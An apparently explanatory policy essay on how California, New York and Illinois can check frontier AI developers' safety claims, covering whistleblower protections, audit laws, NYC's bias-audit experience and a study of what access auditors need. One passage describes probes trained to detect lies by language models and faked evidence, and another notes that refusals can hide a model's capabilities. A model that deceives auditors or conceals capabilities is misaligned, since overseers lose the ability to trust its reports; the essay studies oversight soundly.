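"Illusion" is a fair word for the third row but too strong for the first two. A company that hires outside specialists to attack its models can end their contracts if they complain, and SB 53 gives the specialists no remedy. The gap for other employees matters most when a framework is vague. If the company promised only to "consider" safeguards, an engineer who sees it release a dangerous model may have no violation to report. In New York, she could rely on the older whistleblower law, which also covers substantial dangers to public health or safety.

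### Audits in Illinois and California

Audits can check compliance without an employee having to take the risk of speaking up. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of developers' safety compliance. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 in 2025, and New York has so far only proposed one.

The Illinois audits could help California and New York. If a developer uses one framework everywhere, its Illinois auditor would be checking promises that also bind it in the other two states, and an audit that found a skipped test would be strong evidence of a breach in all three. The audits' usefulness elsewhere depends on whether officials there can see the findings and on what the framework promises. An auditor can verify that a company "considered appropriate measures" without finding out whether the measures worked.

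California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent audits, which can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Bauer-Kahan said the state couldn't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework".

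Frontier developers in California can still avoid an independent audit unless their own frameworks promise one. SB 53 only requires a developer to explain how it approaches outside assessment. As CBS News describes them, the new laws set rules for auditors and audits but don't oblige a frontier developer to hire an auditor, although the article's headline says they require independent audits.

The two laws could still be useful. Before a legislature requires audits, it needs to know who is qualified to do them and what makes an auditor independent, and California now has a way to answer those questions. The registry might also make a voluntary promise more meaningful, because a company could commit in its framework to using an auditor on the state's list.

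### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's experience shows that an audit law can produce very few audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or employees must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify the people they screen.

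Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 373 employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered, and one that decides it isn't has nothing to post. Outsiders can't tell a company with no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law, and the study's title refers to this problem.

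Frontier AI has a smaller version of the same problem. A developer calculates its own training computation, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that a model used 9×10^25 operations rather than 1.1×10^26. SB 53 seems to account for this. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

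The comparison has limits. Perhaps a dozen companies might qualify as large frontier developers, and most are famous, so a missing framework would attract more attention than a missing bias audit at one of several hundred employers. New York's public list of registered developers will make an absence easier to spot.

### What an auditor needs

Even a willing company and a qualified auditor may disagree about what the auditor gets to see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much difference it makes. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three auditing tasks. They then varied three resources:

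- access, from seeing only a model's answers to seeing its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between a question and an answer;
- data, meaning the number of questions the auditor could ask the model;
- computing power, represented by the size of the probe.

In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, as an auditor looking for bias would. The number of questions and the amount of computing power mattered more than access, and the probe could do well with only the model's answers to a large enough sample of questions.

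In the manipulation task, which came closest to checking a developer's claims, the probe had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a question or substituted its response to a different one. Access was decisive, and the early hidden layers helped most. The third task was to detect lies by four language models. Seeing one hidden layer made most of the difference, while extra questions and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lies the probes hadn't trained on, more access didn't always help, but more computing power did.

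Goyal and colleagues conclude that resources can sometimes substitute for one another. If a developer refuses to show its model's internal workings, an auditor might agree to ask more questions instead. But this would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspected the developer of faking its evidence.

These experiments differ in several ways from an audit of a frontier developer. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and the largest language model had 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. None of the tasks measured a dangerous ability such as hacking. The researchers also trained the probes on examples whose true answers they knew, which a real auditor often won't have. The results are better evidence that the kind of access an auditor needs depends on the question than that any particular amount of access is enough.

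The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how little access outsiders can get in practice. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Their work was still valuable, but OpenAI set the terms, and neither California nor New York had a law that would have given investigators better ones.

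An official or auditor also needs the company to have kept its records. Both laws require developers to keep full copies of the documents they redact, but neither requires them to keep test logs. National Law Review advises developers to preserve evaluations, approvals and other evidence for their public statements. Careful companies will probably follow that advice to protect themselves, but a careless one is more likely to have no records, and the state would then have to prove from other evidence that a test never happened.

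### Which claims each state could test

The table shows what each state could do with a developer's most likely claims. New York's column applies from 1 January 2027.

| The developer's claim | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| "Our framework covers all ten topics" | Yes, by reading it | Yes, with help from the Binghamton centre |
| "We published our transparency report on time" | Yes | Yes |
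| "We are too small to be a large frontier developer" | Revenue, often; computing power, only from company records | The same, with a public list of those that have registered |
| "We ran every test we promised" | Only through an investigation or an employee | The same, unless DIGIT makes companies submit records |
| "Our released model refuses dangerous requests" | In part, by using the product | In part, and the centre could do the testing |
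| "Our model is below our danger threshold" | Not without the company's cooperation | Not without the company's cooperation |
| "Our internal use poses little risk" | No | No, though DIGIT could require fuller summaries |
| "We have had no critical safety incident" | Only if someone else reveals one | Only if someone else reveals one |

New York is better placed than California on several points, but mostly because of things it could do and hasn't yet done. DIGIT can make rules but has no known rules on records, and the centre has no right to inspect companies.

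The most important claim to check is whether a model has reached the danger threshold. A state can't settle this by testing the released product, because refusals can hide what the model can do, and only the developer has a version without them. An attorney general could subpoena the logs behind the claim to check whether the company reported its results honestly, but the state might still be unable to rerun the tests.
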